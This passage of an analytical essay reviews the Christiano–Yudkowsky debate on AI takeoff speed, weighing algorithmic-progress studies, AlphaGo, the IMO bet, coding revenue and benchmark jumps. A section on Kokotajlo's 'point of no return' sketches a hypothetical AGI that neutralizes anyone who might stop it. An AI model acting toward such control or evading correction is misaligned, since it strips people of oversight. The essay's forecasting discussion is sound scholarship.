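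By 2025 Google Scholar listed more than 170,000 citations of the transformer paper. In the data of Radicchi and colleagues, the most cited article relative to its field had about 65 times the field's average. If the average machine-learning paper of 2017 had 100 citations, the transformer paper had 1,700 times the average, and under the lognormal curve fewer than one article in a trillion would be cited that often. Even if the average were an implausible 1,000 citations, the odds would be about one in five million. The 2015 paper on residual networks, the source of those shortcut connections, has even more citations.

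This counts against Hanson's expectation, at least at the top of the distribution. But AI grew extremely fast after 2017, and new papers kept citing the same few earlier ones, so some of the excess citations reflect the growth of the field rather than the size of the idea. A full test would compare the whole distribution for machine learning with those for other fields.

Hanson came closest to replying in May 2022, in *Foom Update* on Overcoming Bias. He conceded that recent systems suggest a "substantial influence of architecture on system performance", which differs considerably from his 2014 remark, but he did not think this was obviously out of line with earlier AI. His better argument was that the best systems were not much better than the second and third best. The transformer was a single large innovation, but it gave no team a lasting lead. Google published it, other teams adopted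 it, and OpenAI built the most famous models on it.

### How much came from one idea?

Researchers have since tried to measure the size of such ideas without relying on citations. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) names three inputs to AI progress: computing power, algorithms and data. Computing power has probably contributed most. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho and his colleagues concluded that better algorithms had mattered less than additional computing over the previous decade. They estimated that algorithms made language models about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023, while the computing spent on training grew by a factor of about ten million. Any rich company can buy more computing and increase it smoothly, as Christiano's argument about investment assumed.

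Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find out which ideas produced the 22,000-fold gain. They trained many small language models, changing one component at a time, and measured how much computing each version needed to reach the same score. Most changes since 2017 improved efficiency by a factor of less than 1.5. Going from an LSTM to a modern transformer with all the tested changes made training 7.9 times more efficient, while multiplying the individual gains predicts 21.7 times. If the twenty secret ideas in the earlier example overlapped to the same degree, the team's lead would shrink from 190-fold to about 34-fold.

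Unlike the gains from the small changes, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with scale. It needed about an eighth as much computation as the LSTM to reach an easy target score, and about a twenty-ninth as much to reach a harder one. Gundlach and colleagues extended the two curves to the training budgets of 2023 and got the following breakdown.

| Source of the gain, 2012–2023 | Gain in efficiency | Share of the total on a logarithmic scale |
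|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352 times | 72% |
| Better balance between model size and amount of training text | 3.7 times | 16% |
| Smaller changes together | 2.6 times | 12% |
| All | About 3,360 times | 100% |

The shares use logarithms because the gains multiply. The second row is the "Chinchilla" result, which DeepMind published in 2022. It showed that earlier developers had been making their models too large for the amount of text they trained them on.

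On this account, AI progress is far lumpier than the citation curve implies, with one idea responsible for nearly three-quarters of the measured gain. Gundlach and colleagues concluded that long periods of refinement are separated by rare changes of architecture, which is closer to Yudkowsky's picture than to Hanson's.

In 2017 nobody was training models large enough to get the full 352-fold gain. Companies reached it over the following years as they increased their budgets, which grew about fourfold a year for notable models. Anyone who plotted efficiency during that time would have seen steady improvement. The size of the gain also depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues calculated that a series of ever larger transformers improves by about 63% a year relative to an LSTM, but not at all relative to a slightly older transformer. A single large idea therefore produced a gradual rise.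 Yudkowsky's scenario needs a large idea whose benefits are available immediately, which requires the computing power to be in place already.

The figure of 352 is a long extrapolation. Anson Ho, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, praised the study but objected that it extrapolated results from tiny models across about five orders of magnitude in computing. The share of the two largest ideas stayed above half when Gundlach and colleagues varied the gap between the curves' slopes by 25% in either direction, but nobody has trained a very large LSTM to check the result. The study also left out improvements in training data and stopped at 2023.

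Other measurements attribute more of the progress to small steps. Dwarkesh Patel and a co-author, in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (September 2026), combined a published model design and a public body of training text from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better text made training 12 times as efficient, and better designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. These figures exclude any gain from inventing the transformer, because the comparison started with GPT-2, which already was one. Together, the two improvements made training about 15 times as efficient, based on the paper's figure of 1.57 times a year. Multiplying the separate gains would give 44 times. Patel and his co-author warned that better data may matter less for large models, and that many design changes were valuable because they made large training runs possible.

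*Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (Gundlach, 2026) uses evidence from a public contest to train a small model to a set standard as fast as possible on eight chips. Every record since 2024 is fully documented. Almost all of them beat the previous record by a modest factor, and the total improvement is about 1.6 times a year. This is the kind of progress Hanson describes. But the rules fix the data and roughly the size of the model, and no entry has changed the architecture as deeply as the transformer did. The contest's founder says some of the tricks are unlikely to work on larger models.

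Ho thought better data and a few ideas that help at scale had been important, but that neither fully explained the speed of progress. He guessed that the computing needed for a given ability falls about tenfold a year, with a range from twofold to fiftyfold. Capabilities had kept improving in the year before he wrote, although training budgets hardly grew, and he found this easier to explain by better data.

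If algorithmic gains depend on growing budgets, an AI that improves its own algorithms on a fixed stock of chips will soon make little further progress. Cunningham and colleagues accept the finding but explain it differently, suggesting that researchers developed algorithms suited to large runs because they knew their budgets would grow. With a fixed budget, researchers or an AI might look for algorithms that make better use of small runs, as academic laboratories with few chips already do to some extent.

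## AlphaGo, GPT-3 and later AI as test cases

Both sides also argued from the history of AI itself, a closer comparison than airplanes, bombs or apes. Yudkowsky said several times that AlphaGo, GPT-3 and AlphaFold 2 had surprised people who expected smooth progress. Christiano thought Yudkowsky overstated these jumps and pressed him to predict the next ones. They exchanged a few forecasts in 2021 and early 2022, some of which can now be scored.

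### AlphaGo

In the September 2021 chats, Christiano tried to estimate how far ahead of the earlier trend DeepMind had been. Go players measure differences in strength in *stones*, the head start a weaker player needs for an even game. By his account, Go programs had gained about one stone a year since 1980 and had reached strong amateur level by 2012. The first AlphaGo, about four years later, was four or five stones stronger. This was close to the old rate, and one of the stones came from extra hardware.

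AlphaGo Zero, in 2017, was roughly eight stones stronger again. Christiano redid the calculation in Elo points, the rating scale used in chess. He estimated that Go programs had been improving by 200 points a year and that AlphaGo Zero was about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012. That is 16 years of progress in five years, or 11 years ahead of the trend. He subtracted two years for hardware and a little more because DeepMind had rated its programs partly by games against their own earlier versions, which exaggerates differences. His final guess was about ten years, which he conceded was much more than his initial five or six. AI Impacts counts a jump as a discontinuity if it is at least ten years ahead of the trend, and as a large one at 100 years.

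Yudkowsky suspected that somebody had found, in hindsight, a measure that made the past seem predictable. Christiano answered that his graph of Go progress dated from 2014, before AlphaGo existed. That answers the objection but does not explain the ten years. Christiano's explanation was that individual programmers had set the earlier records. Zen, one of the strongest programs before AlphaGo, was mostly one person's work, and DeepMind then brought in a large team and far more computing.

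The pseudonymous writer Gwern objected to this sort of trend-drawing in a comment that *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* quotes. The older programs relied on Monte Carlo tree search, which judges a move by playing out many possible continuations. Progress with that method had stalled, and programs that used it alone still could not beat human champions in 2021. The trend continued only because DeepMind combined the search with neural networks. Christiano's explanation, based on money, is compatible with Gwern's, based on a new idea, since a well-funded team is more likely to find such an idea and can afford to make it work.

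### AlphaFold 2

In CASP, a contest held every two years, teams predict the shapes of proteins that laboratories have worked out but not yet published. On the hardest targets, the best team's typical score had stayed at or below about 40 out of 100 for a decade. It rose to almost 60 with DeepMind's AlphaFold in 2018 and to 87 with AlphaFold 2 in 2020. Yudkowsky thought the second improvement mattered far more than the first because AlphaFold 2, unlike its predecessor, was accurate enough to start replacing laboratory methods.

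Christiano said he had no idea what AlphaFold 2 was good for or how many people had worked on the problem, and guessed that its value was pretty small. He said research that returned many times its cost would surprise him, but a tenfold return would not if somebody had picked the case because it worked well.

His guess about the value looks wrong in scientific terms. DeepMind released predicted structures for some 200 million proteins in 2022, and two of its researchers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for the work. The commercial value is much harder to judge. DeepMind's lead was short. In July 2021, less than eight months after the contest results, David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington published a program that came close to AlphaFold 2's accuracy. Baker's group already knew that the problem was solvable and roughly how DeepMind had solved it.

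### GPT-3 and the steady line

A language model learns to predict the next word of a text. Its *perplexity* measures how uncertain it is. A perplexity of 20 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely words. Researchers often calculated perplexity on the Penn Treebank, a collection of mostly newspaper articles. Matthew Barnett, a researcher who commented on the 2021 debate, charted the best scores on that collection over time and showed that the GPT models mostly continued the existing trend.

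Gwern replied that each method improves along an S-shaped curve that eventually flattens, so a trend continues only if somebody finds the next method. He thought GPT-3 mattered because it showed that making models bigger still worked, which most researchers had doubted. Alexander accepted this but did not think it weakened Christiano's position, since an industry that keeps finding new methods can still grow at a predictable rate.

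Gwern's second reply was stronger. He argued that no one can tell from a model's score on the Penn Treebank what the model can do. He said a model that needs 0.80 bits to encode each character may be useful, while one that needs 0.90 is largely useless. OpenAI's staff could not have predicted in 2015 that interesting behaviour would begin at around a billion parameters. Yudkowsky called the gradualist argument a "shell game", in which someone points to a smooth underlying trend and then promises that abilities will improve smoothly too.

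Christiano called this "totally bogus". He was willing to predict gradual change in the jobs AI does, the money people pay for it, and scores on any test then in use. He said Yudkowsky could propose another measure if he thought these missed the point, and he was skeptical of anyone who couldn't propose one.

Later research explains part of the disagreement. Rylan Schaeffer and two colleagues at Stanford argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many sudden gains come from all-or-nothing scoring. If a task has ten steps and the model must get every one right, a model that is 80% reliable on each step succeeds 11% of the time, one that is 90% reliable 35% of the time, and one that is 99% reliable 90% of the time. Steady improvement in reliability therefore makes the success rate rise sharply. Anyone who knew the reliability and the number of steps could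 have predicted the rise, but Gwern's complaint was that, in practice, nobody knew those things for the abilities that mattered.

### The Olympiad bet

In November 2021 Christiano and Yudkowsky found a question they disagreed on that would be settled within a few years. It concerned the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), which sets six hard problems over two days. Christiano (2022) wrote down the terms in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. An AI built before one of the contests from 2022 to 2025 had to win a gold medal at that contest under the normal time limits. Christiano put the chance at 8% and Yudkowsky at 16% or more. Christiano separately gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem, which his rule usually took to be problem 6.

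Yudkowsky and Christiano staked reputation, not money. If an AI won gold, Yudkowsky would gain one "bit" of credit, so someone who had trusted the two men equally would give him twice Christiano's weight. If none did, Christiano would gain about an eighth of a bit, a ratio of 1.1 to 1 in his favor. One reader thought even a win for Yudkowsky should shift people's relative trust only to about 1.05 to 1, since neither man had put much effort into the question. Christiano agreed that it would be reasonable not to change one's views much.

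He also said that if he lost, he might raise his estimated chance of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%, and of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%. But he did not think the bet would test whether crowded fields progress smoothly, because few people had invested in automatic theorem proving and there was hardly any trend to extrapolate.

The first near miss came in 2024, when Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, working with a separate geometry program, solved four of the six problems and fell one point short of gold. One of the four was problem 6, which only five human contestants had solved. It didn't count as the hardest problem, because under Christiano's rule problem 3 counted instead in years when problem 6 was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics. The programs also took up to three days on some problems.

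In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind reported gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). According to *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal* (2025), OpenAI's model worked under the contestants' rules, in two 4.5-hour sessions without tools or internet access. It solved five problems and scored 35 points out of 42, exactly the gold threshold, and three former medalists graded its proofs. *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold* (2025) records that OpenAI announced its result right after the closing ceremony, while Google, whose model also scored 35, waited until the following Monday. Yudkowsky won on the gold medal, but neither model solved problem 6, which fit Christiano's low estimate for the hardest problem.

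Users of Manifold, a website where people bet play money on future events, traded for more than three years on *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. The market was to pay out if either Yudkowsky or Christiano acknowledged that an AI had succeeded. In early 2025, traders argued over whether a new model could qualify by solving the 2024 problems, and Christiano answered that he would judge only by the 2025 contest. After the results, a reader of his original post reported that the market had resolved to yes "with Paul confirming".

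Christiano had said he would update less if an AI could win gold in some years without being able to solve the hardest problems, so this result should move him only part of the way from 30% to 50%. He had also expected a win to suggest that engineering effort mattered more than the smooth scaling of machine learning. But Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025) stresses that both winners were general-purpose models, and quotes a DeepMind researcher who said that Google's was very close to the Gemini model already available. General models that improve with training are closer to what Christiano expected than a specialized mathematics program would have been.

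The gold medal was not much of a jump to people who followed the field month by month. Before the contest, Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* (2025) noted that the best general models could already solve two of the six problems on that year's American olympiad. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) adds that Google had reported in May that a Gemini model had solved a medium-hard problem from the American contest. OpenAI's announcement presented the result as part of a steady trend in how long the best humans need per problem, from about 0.1 minutes in one early test of AI mathematics to one minute in the next, ten in the one after, and 100 at the International Olympiad. Yudkowsky had predicted that somebody would always be able to find such a trend afterwards, and nobody had used this one in 2021 to forecast a gold medal in 2025.

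The bet is therefore better evidence about how fast AI would improve than about how abruptly. One reader said in 2022 that he would take Yudkowsky's side for different reasons, and believed that most people in deep learning would go higher than 16%. After the result, another reader admitted to having lost track of what disagreement the bet was meant to test.

### What coding tools earned

Christiano also estimated the value of Codex, the OpenAI program that first powered GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot. He suggested that it might climb quickly to under $10 million a year and then double annually. Yudkowsky gave no figure and said he would have no right to be very surprised if the technology stagnated for five years, or if programmers everywhere adopted it within two.

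Copilot went on sale in June 2022, so the table starts Christiano's curve at its upper limit in that year.

| End of year | Christiano's guess, at most | What companies reported |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $10 million | |
| 2023 | $20 million | Copilot: over a million paying users, or at least $100 million a year at list prices |
| 2025 | $80 million | Claude Code and Cursor: over $1 billion a year each |

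Anthropic, which makes Claude Code, and Anysphere, which makes the code editor Cursor, gave their 2025 figures as annualized revenue, meaning recent sales projected over a full year. In February 2026 Anthropic raised the figure for Claude Code to more than $2.5 billion.

Christiano's guess was about five times too low after one year and at least 25 times too low after three. His guess was for one product, but Claude Code alone passed his ceiling more than tenfold. The pattern of growth fits his view better than the amount does. Sales of coding tools rose from around $100 million to more than $2 billion in two years, roughly quadrupling each year and passing through the values in between. Claude Code's own rise was much more abrupt, from a public launch in May 2025 to a billion dollars a year by November. Yudkowsky had said that if he bet on a big jump in income anywhere, it would be in a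 lightly regulated business like Codex. The two had discussed a bet that Christiano would win if Codex's income grew as a smooth exponential and Yudkowsky would win if it looked jumpier, but they never agreed how to measure it.

Christiano was also wrong about Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that train AI. In 2021 he thought its lead would not last, because Google had caught up quickly, and he expected its large markup to shrink. Nvidia's accounts show a gross margin, the share of sales left after production costs, of about 65% in the year to January 2022 and about 75% three years later. Yudkowsky had remarked that a tenfold markup, sustained while demand for the chips was booming, was "a pretty un-Paul-ish state of affairs". A leading firm can evidently keep its advantage in a well-funded field for longer than Christiano expected.

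### A steady index and sudden scores

The Epoch Capabilities Index has risen fairly steadily. In Epoch AI's tables the best score was 142 in December 2024 (OpenAI's o1), 150 in August 2025 (GPT-5) and 167 in September 2026 (GPT-6 Astra). The best score rose about 12 points a year up to GPT-5 and about 16 a year after it. Epoch found that growth had been slower before April 2024.

Scores on two individual tests, by contrast, rose sharply. On FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of extremely difficult mathematics problems, *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026) reports that the best score was about 5% in July 2025 and that GPT-6 Astra reached 97.6% in September 2026. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a system can work out the rules of unfamiliar games, which people manage every time. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, gave the best system 0.5% at the March 2026 launch and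 GPT-6 Astra 62.7% on 3 September.

A steady rise in ability can produce a sudden rise in one score. Suppose that all the problems in a test are equally hard, and that each index point multiplies a model's odds of solving one by the same factor. For the score to rise from 5% to 97.6% over the 17 index points between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra, that factor must be about 1.48.

| Index points gained | Expected score |
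|---|---|
| 0 | 5% |
| 4 | 20% |
| 8 | 55% |
| 12 | 85% |
| 17 | 98% |

At a constant 16 points a year, the score rises from 20% to 85% in six months. The factor of 1.48 comes from the two reported scores, so the table shows only that steady progress could have produced the rise. Between the two scores, Epoch also replaced the original 50 problems with a corrected set of 43, so errors in the questions may have caused some of the early failures.

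This explanation fits ARC-AGI-3 less well. The top score on it went from almost nothing to 62.7% in less than six months, during which the index would normally gain about eight points. Its designers had built it from tasks that current systems failed, so scores had to start near zero, and AI companies then had a new target. The software around the model also made a large difference. On the same day, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% using memory-management tools designed by OpenAI.

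Averaging many tests into one index hides sudden rises in individual tests, much as world output hides sudden changes in single industries. A new test exaggerates sudden rises, because nobody writes one that existing systems already pass. Christiano had noticed something similar about transformers, which arrived before researchers began using the tests on which transformers helped most.

Neither test existed when Christiano issued his challenge, and he had offered to predict only the tests then in use. But contest mathematics did exist, and he had expected AI to move slowly through the human range on many tasks. General-purpose models went from solving two olympiad problems in the spring of 2025 to solving five that July, and little more than a year later they had solved nearly all of a set of problems meant to challenge professional mathematicians. He never specified a pace, but this progress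 was fast enough to count somewhat against his expectation.

He had also offered to predict revenue, where the record supports him more. *OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says* (Sherwood News, 2026) puts OpenAI's annualized revenue at $6 billion in 2024 and over $20 billion in 2025. That growth was very fast but continuous. Such growth can still surprise people with excellent information. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in May 2026 that the company had planned for tenfold growth a year but had grown in the first quarter at a rate equivalent to eightyfold a year.

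### Where the forecasts part

According to Alexander, Christiano believed that everything would grow at a steady rate, and Yudkowsky believed the same until we suddenly die. An index that rises smoothly up to 2026 is consistent with both views. Yudkowsky also accepted that the decisive technology might bring no big jump on existing tests, only much faster improvement on some task that few people were watching. A sudden rise on a new test is therefore not evidence for his view either, unless the test measures something dangerous.

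Their forecasts did differ on investment. Christiano described an industry that had put trillions of dollars into research and probably had trillions in revenue. Yudkowsky said this sounded "pretty darn prohibited" on his model. He expected regulation and slow adoption to keep AI from earning enough to justify such sums. Tom's Hardware (2026) reported that Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon planned about $725 billion in capital spending for 2026, up from $410 billion in 2025. Most of this is for data centers, not research, and AI revenue is far below trillions, but the world looks much more like the one Christiano described. The 77% growth in spending is also well short of the tenfold increase in a single year that he had said would move him towards Yudkowsky's view.

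Yudkowsky has since put less weight on takeoff speed, and the argument for AI danger in his 2025 book with Soares does not depend on a fast takeoff.

When they settled the Olympiad bet, Yudkowsky listed events he thought likelier in Christiano's world than in his own. They included ordinary programmers earning $10 million a year, $10 trillion spent on training one AI model, and the economy doubling in four years before the world ended. Christiano did not expect the first, and expected the second only after people had faced the main danger from AI. He offered to bet at a 25% chance that world economic growth would exceed 10% for four consecutive years before 2045, provided that both men felt automation was the cause. Under his terms, Yudkowsky would collect once the end of the world looked too close for four more years of progress, which Christiano admitted was "kind of unsatisfying".

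## How much weight a historical comparison can carry

Much of the takeoff debate was about which past events AI resembles. In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Alexander called this "reference class tennis", an old expression for trading comparisons back and forth. One player says AI will be slow because it is an economic change like the Industrial Revolution, and the other says it will be fast because it is an evolutionary step like the one from ape to human. If AI is an invention like the computer, it will take decades of piecemeal work, but if it is like the atomic bomb, it will arrive in a day. Alexander continued the exchange until the players were comparing AI to a turtle, slow because of its metal case, and to a tiger, fast because it is dangerous.

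He thought both men were trying to avoid this game and that neither entirely succeeded. Yudkowsky kept choosing Bitcoin, nuclear weapons, humans and chimpanzees, the Wright brothers, AlphaGo and AlphaFold. Christiano preferred the Agricultural and Industrial Revolutions, chess programs, computers, ships and world output. The lists show how freely comparisons can be chosen. Both include programs that play board games, but Yudkowsky used AlphaGo as an example of sudden progress and Christiano used chess programs as an example of gradual progress. Christiano's list also includes ships, although the *Great Eastern* is one of Grace's ten large jumps.

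The turtle is a bad comparison because having a hard outer case has nothing to do with how fast a technology improves. Christiano's comparisons depend on the claim that heavy spending uses up the easy gains, and Yudkowsky's on the claim that a small design change can unlock general ability. Both claims are about the speed of improvement, and people can test and dispute them. Calling AI an "invention" or an "economic transition" doesn't settle how fast it will improve.

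### Trends and their causes

Yudkowsky had already complained about reference classes in 2013. He listed about a dozen facts about the returns on investing more in some kind of thinking, and they conflict. Each doubling of a chess program's computing power adds roughly the same number of rating points. Chipmakers' spending grew exponentially, but the power of their chips grew even faster. The number of scientific papers doubles about every 27 years, yet he doubted that the world changed more between 1970 and 2010 than in the forty years before.

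He concluded that no single law covers all these cases. He thought it was a mistake to count how often each kind of curve occurs and treat AI as a random draw from those curves, since each has its own causes. He wanted a single model of the causes that would fit all the facts. For chess, such a model would include programmers' work as well as computing power. He cited a later program that was about 500 points stronger than Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion in 1997, and used about a fifth of the computing power.

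Yudkowsky accepted some forecasting from past cases. Psychologists have found that people predict when they will finish their Christmas shopping more accurately by remembering last year than by planning this year's in detail. He thought this worked because one Christmas is much like another. As a counterexample, he cited the economist Robert Lucas, who argued in 1976 that a well-established trade-off between inflation and unemployment had shifted once the authorities tried to exploit it, because people changed their expectations. Yudkowsky expected trends in technology to change in a similar way once AI did the research instead of people.

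He said that when everybody finds a different comparison obvious, it is a sign that the things being compared are too different. Kurzweil chose the steady improvement of computer chips. Hanson chose four earlier accelerations in growth (animal brains, humans, farming and industry) and predicted that after the next one, output would double every week to month. Someone online chose past beliefs that a new world was coming, all of which had been wrong.

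Hanson quoted a version of this complaint in *Foom Debate, Again* on Overcoming Bias, including Yudkowsky's remark that there is "an unlimited number of possible analogies and reference classes". Someone, apparently Hanson, replied there that comparisons do get less useful as things differ more, but don't become useless at any sharp boundary. Two things need only one useful abstraction in common for a comparison to be useful, and many abstractions in social science don't describe internal causes. This is a reasonable defence, since an economist can predict that a shortage will raise a product's price without knowing how the product works. But it doesn't establish how useful a comparison between farming and AI still is, and four accelerations are very few to forecast from.

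In 2021 Yudkowsky still held that AGI would mostly resemble AGI, not humans or the aircraft industry, and said he made little use of base rates. Alexander's complaint that he kept returning to chimpanzees anyway is partly fair. Human evolution is the only known case of general intelligence appearing, so any model of the causes has to fit it, and in 2013 Yudkowsky used it as a constraint on such models. In the 2021 chats he mostly left out the model and offered human evolution as an example of a jump, which makes it one more comparison.

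Reasoning about causes also has a problem, which Karnofsky raised. If he gave a jump in AI more than a 5% chance because it depended on unknown facts about intelligence, he did not see how he could avoid giving the same chance to countless startups with plausible plans to transform their industries. Base rates protect against this kind of credulity. Nobody in the debate had a causal model of intelligence good enough to calculate with, so without base rates they would have had little besides intuition.

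### Choosing what to measure

Alexander imagined an AI whose IQ triples every year. When it goes from 5 to 15, a minor journal reports some improvement on a test, but when it goes from 66 to 200, everything in society changes. The rate of progress is the same in both years, so the graph is smooth, but people living through it would call it a jump.

Most of the cases in the debate allow this kind of choice.

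| Case | Measure that shows a jump | Measure that shows gradual change |
|---|---|---|
| Airplane | Time a piloted machine can stay up under power | Passengers carried |
| Atomic bomb | Explosive energy per kilogram | Damage to a city in one night's bombing |
| Ballistic missile | Speed of a weapon crossing the Atlantic | Range of rockets |
| Human evolution | Abilities of living apes and people | Brain volume in the fossil record |
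| Go programs | Results against the best human players | Yearly gain in strength up to 2016 |

One reader of Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten, repeated the objection that somebody can always find a smooth graph afterwards. The reader accepted that AlphaGo's progress was probably continuous, but only when measured on one rating scale, inside DeepMind's London office, over four of the 54 years of computer Go research.

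A smooth graph chosen after an event is weak evidence that the event was gradual. If an abrupt event looks smooth on one measure in five, someone who tries ten unrelated measures afterward has an 89% chance of finding at least one smooth graph. People who want to find a jump can search in the same way, so the only safeguard is to choose the measure beforehand, as Christiano offered to do.

Even then, people can use a smooth graph to anticipate a sudden effect only if they know which point on it matters. Engineers knew how far a rocket had to fly to cross the Atlantic, but nobody knew which abilities would come with which scores on a language test. Yudkowsky said that people could predict AI's sudden effects from the smooth trends if they had already watched AI develop on a few other planets.

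### World output or control

Christiano's test depends on world output alone, which the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argued is only loosely connected to what worries people about AI. He thought they should care about the *point of no return*, when people lose most of their ability to prevent a catastrophe. AI would cause both that loss and faster growth, but perhaps through different abilities and after different delays. To speed up the whole economy, AI has to be cheaper than workers, and companies have to design products, build factories and displace established firms. A single system that costs a million dollars a day to run might be enough to control a political faction.

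The loss of control could therefore come years before growth speeds up or years after, and Kokotajlo did not claim to know which. He also described a future that would pass Christiano's test for a slow takeoff but give little warning. In it, a government takes over the country's computing centres and trains an AGI that costs $10,000 per hour of thought. The AGI soon neutralizes anyone who might stop it. Because the AGI is so expensive, the economy still doubles over four years before it doubles in one year.

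Kokotajlo's historical example was European colonization. He thought non-Western societies had passed a point of no return by 1700, when European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans. World output was then still on the trend it had followed since antiquity, and growth picked up noticeably only around 1850. The example shows that power can shift a long way without a change in the output trend. But China, Japan and much of India were still independent in 1700, so the point of no return is much easier to see in hindsight. The conquests also took two centuries. Kokotajlo himself warned against relying heavily on such comparisons.

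He proposed to call a takeoff slow if, before the point of no return, smaller failures have given people something to learn from, the leading AIs differ from one another, many people are alarmed, several projects are close to the lead, and the world has already become strange. These criteria describe the danger better than economic output does, but two people could easily disagree about whether they had been met. Christiano's test is cruder, but statisticians could determine whether a takeoff had met it.

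Whether a takeoff counts as "slow" depends on the definition. AI Impacts lists Christiano's test beside Bostrom's definitions, in which a slow takeoff takes decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. A takeoff that lasted five years and included a four-year doubling would be slow by Christiano's test but moderate by Bostrom's definitions.

### Theory before the machine, or after it

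The first atomic bombs were not close to the physical optimum, contrary to the reader's claim, but the claim rests on a useful contrast between technologies built before and after the relevant theory was known. Thomas Savery patented his steam engine in 1698, 126 years before Sadi Carnot worked out the theoretical limit on an engine's efficiency. In between, builders improved their engines mainly by trial and error. The bomb's designers had the physics first, could calculate the benefit of purer uranium, and succeeded at the first test.

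AI has so far been more like the steam engine. Developers know from experiment that larger networks trained on more text do better, and they can fit curves that predict a model's average error quite well. But they have no theory that predicts which abilities will appear at which size or how far current designs are from the best possible one.

People are building AI before they understand it. This favours the gradualists in one respect, because machines built that way tend to start out poor and leave a lot of room for improvement. It favours Yudkowsky in another, because AI developers, unlike Fermi's team, have no theory that predicts where a threshold lies, so they may find one by crossing it. A theory of intelligence might also arrive late, when there is already a lot of hardware to use it on. The history of steam engines doesn't support this last possibility, since Carnot's work attracted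 little attention for years and engines kept improving gradually. But steam is a poor guide to the pace of AI, because a new engine took months to build and a laboratory can test a small AI model in hours.

### What readers made of the exchange

Rafael Harth, a reader of the 2021 transcripts, asked others to rate their views before and after reading one of the transcripts, on a scale from 1 (strongly Christiano) to 9 (strongly Yudkowsky). Among 35 answers, the median moved from 5 to 7 and the mean from 5.2 to 6.06. The sample was small and consisted of people who had read far into a long series on MIRI's conversations. One respondent pointed out that Yudkowsky had argued at length in that transcript, while Christiano had hardly argued at all because he was describing his beliefs to find a bet. Another thought people tend to move towards whatever case they have just read, when they should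 already have allowed for arguments they hadn't heard.

In *Will there be a complete 4 year interval in which world output doubles* (2018), users of the forecasting site Metaculus estimate the probability of a slow takeoff by Christiano's test. Alexander reported in 2022 that the estimate was 69%, after falling about 4% following the debate. He counted the level as a win for Christiano and the fall as a win for Yudkowsky. By April 2025 the estimate was 57%, from 221 forecasters, and it was the same that October. The debate probably explains little of the later fall, because so much else happened in AI between 2022 and 2025.

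The question is also hard to interpret. On the same site, *Will there be a 4 year interval in which world output doubles* (WilliamKiely, 2020) asked only whether such a doubling would happen before 2050, and in October 2025, 92 forecasters put the chance at 43%. A fast takeoff would normally count too, because output that doubles in one year has also doubled over four. The chance of a slow takeoff by 2050 should therefore be no higher than 43%. Unless the two groups disagree, the people who said 57% were either including later decades or assuming that explosive growth will happen at some point.

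### The same cases in 2025 and 2026

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor became the best-known defenders of gradual change in 2025 with their essay "AI as Normal Technology". They count even electricity and the internet as normal in this sense. According to the Berkman Klein Center (2025) at Harvard, they expect AI's effects to depend on long-term diffusion, not sudden breakthroughs. In AI Snake Oil's *AGI is not a milestone*, they call nuclear weapons an "anti-analogy" for AGI, because a system's properties are a poor guide to its effects until people have put it to use. The contrast is weaker than that suggests, because nuclear weapons could not destroy a whole society without years of production and new missiles.

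The comparison with nuclear weapons remains common among people who work on international security. Dumbacher (2025), in *The Path of Most Resistance*, wrote that these weapons strongly influence strategists' thinking, but that AGI is more likely to follow the path of earlier technologies that do no direct physical damage.

Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, compared AI to nuclear technology for its risks, the Industrial Revolution for its effect on work, and computing for its continuity. He argued that no past transition was a true break, because institutions eventually absorbed every one. But his examples include the Black Death, which killed at least a third of Europe's people, so a transition can be absorbed and still be catastrophic. A list of past transitions also cannot include one that ended in human extinction. He also suggested watching whether simple trends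 keep predicting AI's performance, and whether AI systems start improving their own training without human oversight. These tests are more useful than the historical examples because they could show either continuity or a break.

The replies to Narayanan and Kapoor depend less on history. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* bases its disagreement on the expectation that AI will enter a loop of self-improvement within two to ten years, after which arguments about what AI cannot do will no longer matter. This is the kind of causal argument Yudkowsky asked for in 2013, and it is only as reliable as the estimates of how strong the loop will be. A 2026 reply, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, suggests that Narayanan and Kapoor's essay stayed popular mainly because people would like it to be true, but that is not evidence about AI either way.

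Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, uses some of the old cases for purposes other than predicting a jump. It uses evolution mainly to show that a training process can produce unintended desires. For example, people evolved to like energy-rich food, then invented sweeteners without calories. It uses nuclear reactors, mainly Chernobyl, to show how hard it is to control a fast process with narrow safety margins.
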